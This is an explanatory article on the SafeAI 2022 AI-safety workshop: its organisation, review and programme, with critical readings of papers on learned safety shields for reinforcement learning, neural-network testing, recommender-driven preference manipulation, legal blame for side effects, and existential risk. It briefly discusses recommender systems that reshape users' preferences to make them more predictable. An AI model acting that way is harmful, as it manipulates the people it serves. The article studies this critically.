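# SafeAI 2022, the Fourth AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety

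## How the workshop was organised

SafeAI 2022 was a research workshop on AI safety, the study of how to build and run artificial intelligence systems so that they do not cause harm. It was the fourth in a yearly series that began in 2019 and is held alongside the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the largest annual conferences in the field. AAAI had planned to hold its 2022 conference in Vancouver but moved every session online. The workshop ran for half a day on 28 February 2022 and a full day on 1 March. Its papers were published as volume 3087 of CEUR-WS, a free online series of workshop proceedings.

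A large AI conference selects the papers for its main programme through a competitive review covering the whole field. Workshops are smaller meetings that run alongside it, each on one subject and with its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers. Researchers bring early results and position papers (papers that argue for a view) as well as finished studies. AAAI (2023) listed 39 workshops for the 2022 conference, most of them a day long, and opened them to anyone who registered, including people not attending the main conference. Some of the other workshops overlapped with SafeAI in subject, including those on attacks on machine-learning systems, dependable and secure machine learning, and the engineering of trustworthy autonomous systems. In the collective report on the workshops by Aha, Alderucci and colleagues, the organisers of three other workshops put their audiences at roughly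 50 to 80 people, but SafeAI's organisers gave no attendance figure.

In the call for papers, the SafeAI organisers asked for ways to "bridge short-term with long-term issues", and they listed a wide range of topics. Any safety engineer would recognise some of them, such as monitoring a system while it runs, safety standards, certification and experience from industry. Others come from research on more general and more capable systems, including reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing the task its designers had in mind, and corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system or switch it off. Liability and ethics were also on the list. The organisers knew that such a mixture could lead to bad-tempered discussions. In their opening slides, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) warned that somebody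 could probably find grounds to criticise any paper harshly, since most authors would have missed some important issue, and asked the audience to keep its criticism constructive.

### Organisers and reviewers

Nine co-chairs ran the workshop and edited its proceedings. Five worked at universities: José Hernández-Orallo (Universitat Politècnica de València), Xin Cynthia Chen (University of Hong Kong), Xiaowei Huang (University of Liverpool), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (University of Cambridge) and John McDermid (University of York). Gabriel Pedroza came from CEA LIST, which is part of the French atomic energy commission, a state research body. Mauricio Castillo-Effen worked for the American aerospace and arms company Lockheed Martin, and Huáscar Espinoza for ECSEL JU, a European public-private partnership for electronics research. Richard Mallah represented the Future of Life Institute, an American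 non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

The programme committee, which reviewed the papers, had a similar make-up. SafeAI's *Committees* page lists 49 people, beginning with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, known for his work on the long-term risks of AI. Airbus, Thales, Intel, NVIDIA and Huawei all had staff on the committee. Six members worked for carmakers, car suppliers or a self-driving company (BMW, Audi, Renault, DENSO, Valeo and Argo AI). That is a lot for a computer-science workshop, and it helps explain why so much of the programme concerned vehicles and other machines that need approval before use.

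### The call for papers and the review

Authors could submit a full technical paper of six to eight pages, a position paper of four to six pages, or a proposal for a talk without a paper, which needed only a one-page abstract. Two or three committee members reviewed each paper. The review was single-blind, so authors did not know who reviewed their papers, but they could choose to submit anonymously themselves.

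The extended deadline for papers was 19 November 2021. The organisers promised decisions for 6 December in the call and for 8 December on SafeAI's *Submissions* page, so the committee had less than three weeks to review 53 submissions. Two or three reviewers for each paper would have meant between 106 and 159 reviews, a manageable load of about two or three per committee member. Reviewers on this timetable could judge whether a paper was relevant and coherent, but they had little time to check code or repeat experiments, so acceptance doesn't imply that they did.

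Three of the co-chairs were also authors. Huang co-wrote one of the full papers, and Espinoza and Pedroza each co-wrote a poster. Such overlap is common in a small field, but review was single-blind, so the committee could see who had written each submission, and the call contained no rule on submissions by co-chairs.

Papers published on CEUR-WS cannot be withdrawn. Authors keep their copyright and release the text under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. The organisers compared CEUR-WS to a preprint server, where researchers post papers themselves. The two are similar in access and copyright, but the workshop's committee had reviewed these papers before publication. Authors could also choose to keep an accepted paper out of the proceedings. The organisers gave no reason for this in the call, but workshops usually offer the option because many journals and conferences refuse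 work that has already appeared in an archival publication.

Chen sent *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)* to CEUR-WS on 1 February, and it went online on 15 February, thirteen days before the first session, according to its front page (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2022). The published papers therefore could not draw on the discussion at the workshop. The organisers also planned a special journal issue for after the workshop.

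### Sessions and speakers

Each session began with a short pitch for each paper, followed by a common panel with appointed discussants. In 2021, according to that edition's web page, presenters had ten minutes each, and the organisers told them not to worry about the limit, since a workshop talk could at best be "an advert for the paper". Discussants critically reviewed the session's papers and prepared the debate, while a chair kept time and brought in the audience. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same arrangement for 2023, so the ten-minute limit very probably applied in 2022 as well.

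SafeAI's *Program* allots 55 minutes to a session of three papers and 70 minutes to a session of four. If each talk took ten minutes, that left 25 or 30 minutes for the panel debate. The session on interpretability and accountability had only 25 minutes for two papers, so its panel probably lasted no more than five minutes.

Of the eleven discussants, five were co-chairs, two were invited speakers and four had papers or posters of their own. In 2021 the organisers had suggested that discussants would typically be committee members or presenters from other sessions. Huang, however, was a discussant in the session that included *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier et al., 2022), which Huang had co-written.

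The table below lists the five sessions with their chairs and papers. "Robustness" in the third session's title means that a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy or somebody has tampered with them. Reinforcement learning, the subject of the fourth, trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. CNNs, in the fifth, are convolutional neural networks, which are widely used to recognise images.

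| Session | Chair | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bias, Fairness and Value Alignment | José Hernández-Orallo | Ashton and Franklin, *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems*; Serna and colleagues, *IFBiD*; Putzel and Lee, *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* |
| 2. Interpretability and Accountability | John McDermid | Jung and colleagues, *A Gray Box Model for Characterizing Driver Behavior*; Ashton, *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects using Causal Graphs* |
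| 3. Robustness and Uncertainty | Xin Cynthia Chen | Ma and colleagues, *Efficient Adversarial Sequence Generation for RNN with Symbolic Weighted Finite Automata*; Gerber and colleagues, *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates...*; Alshareef and colleagues, *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*; Nair and colleagues, *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation* |
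| 4. Safe Reinforcement Learning | Richard Mallah | Ro and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*; He and colleagues, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (Best Paper Award); Xiong and colleagues, *HiSaRL*; Godbout and colleagues, *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* |
| 5. AI Testing and Assessment | Mauricio Castillo-Effen | Schwaiger and colleagues, *Beyond Test Accuracy*; Nayyar and colleagues, *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*; Reuel and colleagues, *Using Adaptive Stress Testing to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas in Autonomous Systems* |

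Poster presenters had two minutes each to introduce their work, in three batches. They then showed it in an online exhibition during the breaks and at the end of the first day.

There were two keynotes. Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia opened the workshop with "Distribution-aware Test Adequacy for Neural Networks". On the second afternoon Ganesh Pai, of the engineering contractor KBR and NASA's Ames Research Center, spoke under the title "Towards Certification of Machine Learning in Aeronautical Applications". The programme also had three invited talks:

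- Shiri Dori-Hacohen (University of Connecticut), "Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents"
- Roel Dobbe (TU Delft), "A System Safety Perspective for Developing and Governing Artificial Intelligence"
- Bonnie W. Johnson (Naval Postgraduate School, a university of the US Navy), "Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids"

Two research programmes each had a 90-minute special session. Lucas Cordeiro of the University of Manchester chaired the session on EnnCore, a British project on neural networks. SafeAI's *EnnCore* page lists the other speakers as Edoardo Manino, André Freitas, Yi Dong, Mustafa A. Mustafa and Mathias Lechner. Bertrand Braunschweig, François Terrier and Rodolphe Gélin chaired the session on Confiance.ai, a largely French programme of companies and research institutes. They gave the first talk, "The wall of safety for AI", and SafeAI's *Confiance.ai* page lists six more, including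 Agnès Delaborde's "Can we measure trust?".

The keynotes and the two research programmes' special sessions filled four and a half hours in total. The five sessions for peer-reviewed papers, including panels, took only five minutes more. The organisers scheduled the slots to suit the speakers' time zones, so the second day started at 8:00 UTC, which was midnight in Vancouver.

### Submissions, acceptances and the published record

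The organisers accepted 18 full papers, 3 talks and 12 posters from the 53 submissions. In their entry in the report by Aha and colleagues, they give acceptance rates of 34.0% for full papers and 62.3% for all 33 accepted items. Position papers are not listed separately, so any that the committee accepted must be among the full papers or the posters.

The numbers differ slightly from the programme and from *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*, the entry for the proceedings in dblp, a widely used computer science bibliography.

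| | Organisers' report | Programme | dblp index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full papers in the five sessions | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Posters | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Talks without a paper | 3 | 3 | none |
| Special sessions | 2 sessions | 2 sessions | 2 papers |

The three invited talks probably came in through the ordinary call for papers and are probably the three talks in the acceptance figures. On SafeAI's *Speakers* page, Dobbe's abstract mentions a "technical talk proposal" and Johnson's a "technical talk", which was the call's name for a submission without a paper. The organisers did not confirm this, and the word "invited" suggests that they approached the speakers.

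There are two possible explanations for the number of full papers, both also inferences. Each special session contributed one paper to the proceedings, and adding these two to the other 16 gives 18. If the organisers counted this way, their 34.0% rate includes two papers from groups that had a session to themselves. Alternatively, two accepted papers may have been withdrawn before the programme was final. The first explanation fits the total well, but one or two withdrawals would not be unusual. Counting only the 16 papers in the sessions, the rate would be 30.2%.

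Four contributions on the programme are missing from the dblp index. Two are session papers, by Alshareef and colleagues and by Nayyar and colleagues. The other two are posters: *Near-Term AI as an Existential Risk Factor*, by Ben Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, and one by Michael Klaes and colleagues on a framework for arguing that an AI component meets a numerical safety target.

One of the four papers missing from dblp's list did appear in the proceedings. CEUR-WS hosts the paper by Alshareef and colleagues, and another bibliography, researchr, places it in volume 3087. dblp also lacks the co-chairs' summary of the workshop, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2022)* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022), which belongs to the same volume. Authors could keep their papers out of the proceedings, and this may well explain why the other three are missing,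 but their absence from dblp is weak evidence for it.

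## Experiments on safe agents and tests of neural networks

The workshop's Best Paper Award went to *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), by Chloe He, Borja G. León and Francesco Belardinelli of Imperial College London. According to SafeAI's *Best Paper Award* (2022), the programme committee nominated the papers with the best review scores, and the workshop chairs then voted on them during the event.

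The paper belonged to the session on safe reinforcement learning, which had three other papers. Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter worked on learning under imperfect safety constraints. Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan proposed HiSaRL, a hierarchical framework for safe learning. Godbout and colleagues used game theory to study risk-sensitive learning, where the agent's objective considers how bad outcomes may be as well as the average reward.

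### Shields without a hand-built model

A shield is a filter between an agent and its environment. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, proposes an action. The shield checks whether that action may lead to a violation and, if so, replaces it with another. A violation is a time step at which a formal safety specification does not hold. In one environment that He and colleagues used, the specification is that the agent must stay off the red squares until the episode ends.

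To check an action, a shield needs to predict its effects. In the original version, which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018, engineers write a simplified model of the environment beforehand and can then prove that the shield works. Such a model is difficult to write for a complicated environment, and any mistake in it carries over to the shield. In 2021, Giacobbe and colleagues avoided the hand-built model for agents that learn in a computer simulation. Their shield runs the simulator a limited number of steps ahead. It needs access to the simulator whenever the agent acts, and it may not detect a danger beyond those steps until it is too late to avoid it.

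He and colleagues instead used a world model, a model of the environment that the agent learns from its own experience. They started from Dreamer, an existing agent that learns such a model and trains its policy on predicted experience. Dreamer makes its predictions in a "latent" space, a compressed representation of what the agent observes, which gives latent shielding its name. They added a violation predictor, a neural network that labels each compressed state safe or unsafe. It learns from labels that come with the experience, so something in the environment has to report at every step whether a violation has occurred. This is a much weaker assumption than having a full model of the environment.

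When the policy proposes an action, the shield uses the world model to generate N possible futures. Each begins with that action, then follows the agent's usual policy, plus a little random noise, for a fixed number of steps. A future counts as unsafe if the predictor labels any state in it unsafe. If the share of unsafe futures exceeds a threshold, the shield rejects the action and tries others until it finds one with a safe future. If it finds none, the agent acts at random.

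With N = 20 and a threshold of 0.15, the shield overrides an action if four of the sampled futures are unsafe (a share of 0.20), but allows it if three are (exactly 0.15). This follows the paper's algorithm, whereas its formula for the shielded policy would also override at 0.15. Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of the risk. Even with a perfect world model, an action with a 25% chance of leading to a violation would produce three or fewer unsafe futures, and so be allowed, about 23% of the time.

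During training, the agent receives a negative reward in place of the normal one whenever a violation occurs or the shield intervenes, so its policy gradually proposes fewer such actions. The shield also starts late, because an untrained predictor might label every state unsafe. The shield would then block exploration, and the agent would never gather the experience needed to correct the predictor. In the grid environment, He and colleagues left the shield off for ten episodes, switched it on for every third episode and then every second one, and used it all the time after episode 30. They compared the first 100 training episodes with and without this schedule, averaging over five agents, and the agents with the delayed start consistently received more reward.

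### Results in two toy environments

In the first environment, Visual Grid World, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and moves to randomly placed targets while avoiding red squares. The layout either stays fixed or varies. In the second, Cliff Driver, a car has 20 time steps to get as close as possible to a cliff edge without going over. At each step, the controls stick and repeat the previous action with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5.

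He and colleagues compared their agent with unshielded Dreamer, Dreamer with the simulator-based shield, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which uses no world model and tries to keep the expected cost of violations below a limit. They trained each agent five times from different random seeds. The table gives averages per test episode for the three Dreamer agents, with standard deviations in brackets.

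| Task | Measure | Latent shield | No shield | Simulator-based shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | Reward | 15,067 (434) | 13,148 (249) | 12,468 (620) |
| | Violations | 0.30 (0.76) | 2.25 (1.60) | 0 (0) |
| Grid, varying layouts | Reward | 8,084 (2,221) | 6,825 (1,427) | 1,938 (3,552) |
| | Violations | 4.50 (3.59) | 33.7 (16.28) | 0 (0) |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | Reward | 8.57 (2.96) | 10.76 (3.29) | 10.50 (3.28) |
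| | Violations | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | Reward | 8.10 (4.99) | 6.63 (8.07) | 7.10 (9.52) |
| | Violations | 0.18 (0.84) | 0.54 (1.53) | 0.22 (1.18) |

The grid results are the best evidence for the method. On both kinds of layout, the latent shield cut test violations by a factor of about 7.5 compared with no shield, and the agent also earned more reward. The simulator-based shield prevented every violation, but its agent earned less reward, especially on varying layouts. The latent shield still allowed 4.5 violations per episode, which is a lot for a method whose purpose is safety.

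On the cliff the case is much weaker. When the controls seldom stuck, none of the three agents went over the edge in testing, so there was nothing left for the latent shield to prevent, and its agent earned less than the unshielded one (8.57 against 10.76). When the controls stuck half the time, He and colleagues concluded that their agent outperformed the others. But the difference from the simulator-based shield is 0.18 violations against 0.22, with standard deviations of 0.84 and 1.18, which is no real difference. They also restricted the simulator-based shield to four values of acceleration, so it may have driven more clumsily than it had to. They were impressed that their shield kept up with only 20 sampled futures against the other's 1,024. (Their list of settings gives 10 for this task.)

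Violations during training matter more for a real machine because those are what break it. With a fixed layout, the latent shield reduced them from 2,306 to 1,262, and on the cliff from 90 to 58 and from 158 to 92. With varying layouts, they fell only from 15,309 to 14,018, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. CPO had the most training violations in every task, but it trained for twice as long in the grid and five times as long on the cliff. Halving its 18,705 violations on varying layouts gives about 9,350, well below the latent shield's total, although CPO learned the task very badly.

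The grid also requires little foresight. The shield looked two steps ahead in this test, and an agent that can always stand still never gets into a position where a violation is inevitable. He and colleagues also don't say whether the unshielded agent received the same penalty for violations as the shielded one, so some of the improvement may come from the penalty.

They acknowledge two main limits. Their shield has no formal guarantee, because an action that the world model predicts is safe may be unsafe in reality. The agent must also enter unsafe states during training, unless it can first learn from earlier data, because the predictor learns to recognize violations from examples. However, an engineer can reconstruct the predicted futures that triggered the shield.

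### Later work on learned shields

Belardinelli continued this work with Alexander Goodall, also at Imperial College. Their paper *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) called latent shielding "fairly short-sighted". Predicting further ahead does not solve the problem, because a world model's errors add up over a long prediction. They added safety critics, networks that estimate the penalty for violations after the last predicted step. These let the shield judge safety over 30 steps while predicting only 15. They also trained a separate backup policy to avoid violations, whereas the older shield had only tried other actions.

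They tested the method on five Atari games with DreamerV3, a newer version of Dreamer, and it reduced violations in all five. In Kung Fu Master, violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936. In Enduro, a racing game, they fell only from 167,933 to 132,147, which is still more than the 108,000 of Rainbow, an agent with no safety mechanism. Each figure comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much is luck. They also did not compare the method with the original latent shield.

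The paper also offers a guarantee of sorts. Suppose that in every state the learned model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps ahead. Then the share of safe futures among m samples lies within ε of the true probability of staying safe, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ).

For Atari, Goodall and Belardinelli used ε = 0.09 and m = 512 and looked 30 steps ahead. With these settings, the formula gives a confidence of about 75%, but only if the model is accurate to within 0.003 in every state. They call this accuracy assumption "quite strong", and for Atari they could only hope that training would bring the model close enough.

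Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, moved on to simulated robots and trained each agent five times. In the simplest task, their best version had 9,354 violations during training, against 24,996 for a DreamerV3 agent with adjustable penalties and no shield, but it earned slightly less reward (17.3 against 19.2). Without any penalty, the shielded agent's results varied widely. They suspected that the policy kept steering towards the hazard while the shield kept braking. This suggests that the penalty in the 2022 paper is a necessary part of the method.

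Latent shielding assumes that after the proposed action the agent will carry on with its usual policy. Goodall and Belardinelli's newest method, in *RECREG* (2026), assumes instead that the backup policy takes over, and allows the action if the backup could probably still keep the agent safe. This seems the better test, since the shield no longer blocks an action from which the agent could easily recover just because its usual policy is reckless. They prove safety guarantees for environments small enough to list every state. On the Atari game Seaquest, over five runs, the new shield earned more reward than their 2023 method and kept violations low, but there the guarantee again requires an accurate world model. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does without a world model and shields an agent with a learned estimate of future costs, but its bound on violations depends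 on the accuracy of that estimate.

One approach is to measure the model's errors and allow a margin for them. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) did this in *JEPA-Shield* for simulated vehicles that park using camera images. They compared their world model's predictions with what happened on 1,000 trajectories kept out of training, and chose an error margin large enough to cover 95% of cases. Their shield widens each predicted path by this margin and accepts a manoeuvre only if the whole widened path is clear and the vehicle can still stop safely. There were no violations in 288 trials, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

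For comparison, Kim and colleagues also applied a learned safety predictor to the world model's futures, much like the one in the 2022 paper, but used it to penalise plans rather than block them. With this predictor, between 12.5% and 41.7% of episodes were unsafe, depending on the task. Their own guarantee also has gaps. It covers errors in predicted motion but not in the obstacle map that the system infers from the camera, and it applies to a plan carried out without changes, whereas their system replans continually.

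Other researchers have tried to keep formal guarantees while learning the environment's probabilities from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that allows for the worst case among all the probabilities consistent with the data, which guarantees safety with high confidence. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute the shield as the agent explores. They name balancing exploration against safety during learning as one of the challenges, a problem He and colleagues had addressed with a delayed start.

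### Testing trained networks

The workshop's papers on testing and Matthew Dwyer's opening keynote were about finding faults in a network before it is used, whereas a shield works while the agent is acting. Dwyer spoke about test adequacy, a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests covers the situations a system may encounter. For ordinary software, testers can measure which parts of the program their tests have run, or divide up the permitted inputs according to a written specification. Neither method works well for a neural network, because every input runs through essentially the same computation and nobody has written down what counts as, say, a valid picture of a street.

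Researchers had proposed measuring how thoroughly a neural network has been tested by the values that its individual neurons take. In the abstract that SafeAI published, Dwyer objected that such work ignores the data distribution, which is the range of inputs that the network is meant to handle and how likely each one is. A tester can raise the score with meaningless images, which wastes effort and makes the testing look more thorough than it is. In an earlier talk, *Distribution-aware Validation and Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), Dwyer had compared the data distribution to a precondition in software, a condition that inputs must meet for a function's guarantees to apply.

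The keynote presented an alternative called input distribution coverage, which *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) later described in full. The method first filters out test inputs that look unlike the training data. It then uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns to compress each input into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. These numbers often correspond to recognisable features. For a set of simple pictures with 4,096 pixels each, the model compressed each picture into six numbers. Five matched horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth carried no information.

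The method divides each feature's range into intervals and counts how many combinations of intervals the tests have reached. Five features with ten intervals each form ten pairs with 100 combinations per pair, so covering every pair requires reaching 1,000 combinations. Covering all five features at once would require 100,000. Developers can choose how many features to combine according to how critical the system is. Dola and colleagues found that test sets with higher coverage also contained more inputs that exposed faults.

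But the generative model learns from the same kind of data as the network under test. If a driving dataset contains no snow, the filter may discard snowy pictures as unrealistic, and a set of tests could reach full coverage without including any. Dwyer's comparison with preconditions implies that something else must catch such inputs while the system is running. The value of full coverage therefore depends on both the training data and that runtime check.

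In *Beyond Test Accuracy*, Schwaiger, Schwienbacher and Roscher (2022) studied the effects of compressing an image classifier to fit on a small device. They used three networks, with about 62,000, 750,000 and 11 million parameters, and two datasets, one of everyday objects and animals and one of German traffic signs. They compressed the networks by pruning, which removed up to 72.5% of the connections, by storing the numbers with fewer bits, and by both methods together.

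Compression lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but pruning changed up to 7.5% of the predictions. In a test set of 10,000 images, that would be 750 changed answers, with a net loss of fewer than 100 correct ones, because the compressed network also gets some images right that the original got wrong. Accuracy on individual classes moved by up to 15 points, and Schwaiger and colleagues found no pattern in which classes changed. These are maximum figures, and they exclude about half of the 4-bit networks, which compression had damaged severely. Anyone who tests a network for safety and then compresses it should test it again, class by class, because the overall score could hide a 15-point drop on a class such as stop signs.

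In *Comparing Vision Transformers and Convolutional Nets for Safety Critical Systems*, Filipiuk and Singh (2022) asked whether a different type of network would be safer to begin with. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, whereas convolutional networks build up a picture of the whole from small neighbouring areas. Their poster cited earlier findings that transformers are more robust and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and included an experiment on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer*, Pinto and colleagues have since called such conclusions "mostly misleading", partly because the earlier comparisons left out the newest convolutional networks.

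That criticism matters less for *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety*, in which Filipiuk and Singh went on to combine different types of network and measure, among other things, how consistently they make the same errors. Such a combination can help even if neither type is more robust than the other, as long as they tend to fail on different images.

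## Arguments about harm, responsibility and certification

The shield built by He and colleagues learned from labels that marked which states were violations. Such labels are easy to supply when the only danger is a red square, but much harder for a system that recommends videos or decides who may be committing fraud, because people disagree about what counts as harm and who is responsible for it. Several contributors to SafeAI 2022 worked on those questions. Others asked how an engineer can justify claiming that a system is safe enough to use.

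### Systems that change what people want

Many online services use machine learning to infer what their users like, often from their behaviour. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argued that such a system changes the preferences it is meant to learn. A recommender system uses what it has learned about each user to choose which videos or products to show them. Those choices affect what users do next, and people's preferences form partly from their own past behaviour.

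Recommenders show popular items more often, which makes those items even more popular, and people tend to like what they have seen often. Users therefore grow more alike and easier to predict, which suits the owner of the service. Ashton and Franklin also cited a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly altered participants' answers about their own views. Participants often changed their views to match the altered answers.

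If a recommender's predictions improve, it may have learned more about its users or made them more predictable. This matters for research on value alignment, which tries to give AI systems goals that match human values. Stuart Russell has proposed machines that begin uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. If such a machine has already shaped that behaviour, it is learning partly from the effects of its own actions.

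One objection is that friends, books and schools also change people's preferences, and nobody calls all of that manipulation. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) responded in *Recognising the importance of preference change* by separating permissible changes from manipulation and considering what people want their own preferences to become. Somebody who asks an app to help them enjoy exercise has agreed to the change, but somebody whose taste drifts towards angry videos probably hasn't. The line is hard to draw when no designer meant to manipulate anybody. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which Ashton co-wrote, examined the difficulties of defining and measuring manipulation in such cases.

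Ashton and Franklin also overstated the problem by calling it impossible to know whether a system has learned its users' preferences or altered them. A service could give a random group of users an unpersonalised feed and compare how their tastes develop with those of other users. That would measure the change, but someone would still have to judge whether it was acceptable.

The argument applies to the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which had a rule on systems that distort people's behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed extending the rule to preferences, because a system could otherwise escape it by changing what people want without immediately changing what they do.

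### Side effects and blame

Ashton's second paper at the workshop, *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022), dealt with harm that a system causes while pursuing its goal. Researchers usually call such harm a side effect if the agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, leaves it out. Ashton objected that this definition is vague and that the label implicitly lowers responsibility for the harm.

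Ashton began with medicine, where a side effect is a reaction the treatment is not meant to produce. We therefore have to know what was intended to identify side effects. In law and philosophy, anyone who intends an end is also taken to intend the steps it requires. Ashton called this the omelette requirement, because nobody can intend to make an omelette without intending to break eggs.

The method uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The analyst marks the outcomes the agent's policy aims at, then every intermediate step those outcomes require. Anything else the policy causes is a side effect.

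Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel, and a large vase blocks the only doorway. The robot drives into the vase and smashes it, and the noise wakes a baby. The graph has one path from the robot's movement through the smashed vase to the parcel, and a branch from the smashed vase to the baby. Neither harm is in the reward function, so both are side effects under the usual definition. Under Ashton's definition, smashing the vase was an intended means because the robot needed the vase out of the way, and only waking the baby was a side effect.

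Ashton then grades the blame with the four levels of the Model Penal Code, a model criminal law that many American states have adopted at least in part:

- **Purpose:** the actor aimed at the result.
- **Knowledge:** the actor knew that the result was almost certain.
- **Recklessness:** the actor could foresee the result and went ahead anyway.
- **Negligence:** a reasonable person would have foreseen it.

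Waking the baby cannot fall under purpose, but it could fall under any of the other three.

The weak point is that the result depends on how the analyst draws the graph. The robot needed the vase only to move, not to break. If the analyst draws "vase moves" and "vase breaks" as separate events, the breakage also becomes a side effect, and the blame for it may decrease. A manufacturer and an injured customer would have good reasons to draw different graphs.

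It's also unclear what a trained network intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal definition of intent that depends on the agent's own model of what causes what, and compares it with Ashton's seven criteria for a legal definition. The formal definition meets several of the criteria but covers only results that the agent wants. Ashton (2021) quoted broader wording from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, under which people also intend a result if they know it would ordinarily follow from the success of their plan. Under that wording, an operator who was sure that the baby would wake intended to wake it. The Model Penal Code would classify the same state of mind as knowledge.

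More recent work extends causal tests to several AI agents acting together. *AUDITA* (2026) uses a legal test that counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. An agent that had a duty to act and did nothing can also count as a cause.

### Existential risk without superintelligence

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI systems much less capable than a person can add to the danger of humanity being destroyed. Many arguments that AI poses this danger assume a machine at least as capable as a person. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented the work as a poster at SafeAI and published the full version in August 2022, thanking two of the workshop's co-chairs and its reviewers.

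They took their definitions from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship would count, as would extinction. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons even if the war itself would not end civilisation.

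Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen traced several routes from existing AI to such catastrophes. Recommender systems can spread false claims about vaccines, which makes pandemics harder to contain. Rivalry between states over AI can lead developers to neglect safety and can raise the chance of war. Surveillance systems help repressive governments stay in power. In their diagram, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk. They therefore thought it especially important for future research, but stressed that this conclusion was highly uncertain.

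The diagram has no quantities, and its arrows differ greatly in importance. One runs from AI training to climate change, supported by an estimate that training a single language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A thousand times that amount would still be less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's yearly emissions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also largely set aside the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so their argument cannot establish whether AI raises that risk overall.

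They responded to doubts about probability by arguing that when the possible loss is so large, even a small reduction in its likelihood is worth a lot. That is a good reason to study the routes they found. But one could draw a similar diagram for television or the smartphone, so deciding which route to work on first requires estimates of size.

### A measure of misalignment

Dori-Hacohen's invited talk presented work in progress that treated misalignment as a matter of degree. It took a mathematical model of controversy among people, which Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan had published in 2017, and adapted it to groups that may include AI systems. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), including Dori-Hacohen, later set out the full model in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*.

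In its simplest form, misalignment is the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group have incompatible goals on a given subject. The full version also considers how much each of them cares. For every pair of agents i and j, let c be the degree of conflict between their goals, from 0 to 1, and let w be the importance that each attaches to the subject, also from 0 to 1. The score for the subject is the average over all pairs of

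c(i, j) × √(w(i) × w(j)).

Kierans and colleagues applied this to a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the shop wants to clear its stock, and the recommender tries to maximise the value of each purchase.

| Pair | Conflict | Importance to each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and shop | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
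| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Shop and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.42. For groceries, where all three want much the same thing, the score is 0.09, and the mean of the two subjects is 0.26. A single verdict of "aligned" or "misaligned" would not show that the same recommender serves the customer well in one part of the shop and badly in another.

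Kierans and colleagues noted that these scores match intuition, but the match was almost guaranteed because they chose the conflict and importance values themselves. How to learn an agent's goals remains an open question. The model also leaves out differences in power, although a recommender influences what the customer sees far more than the customer influences the recommender.

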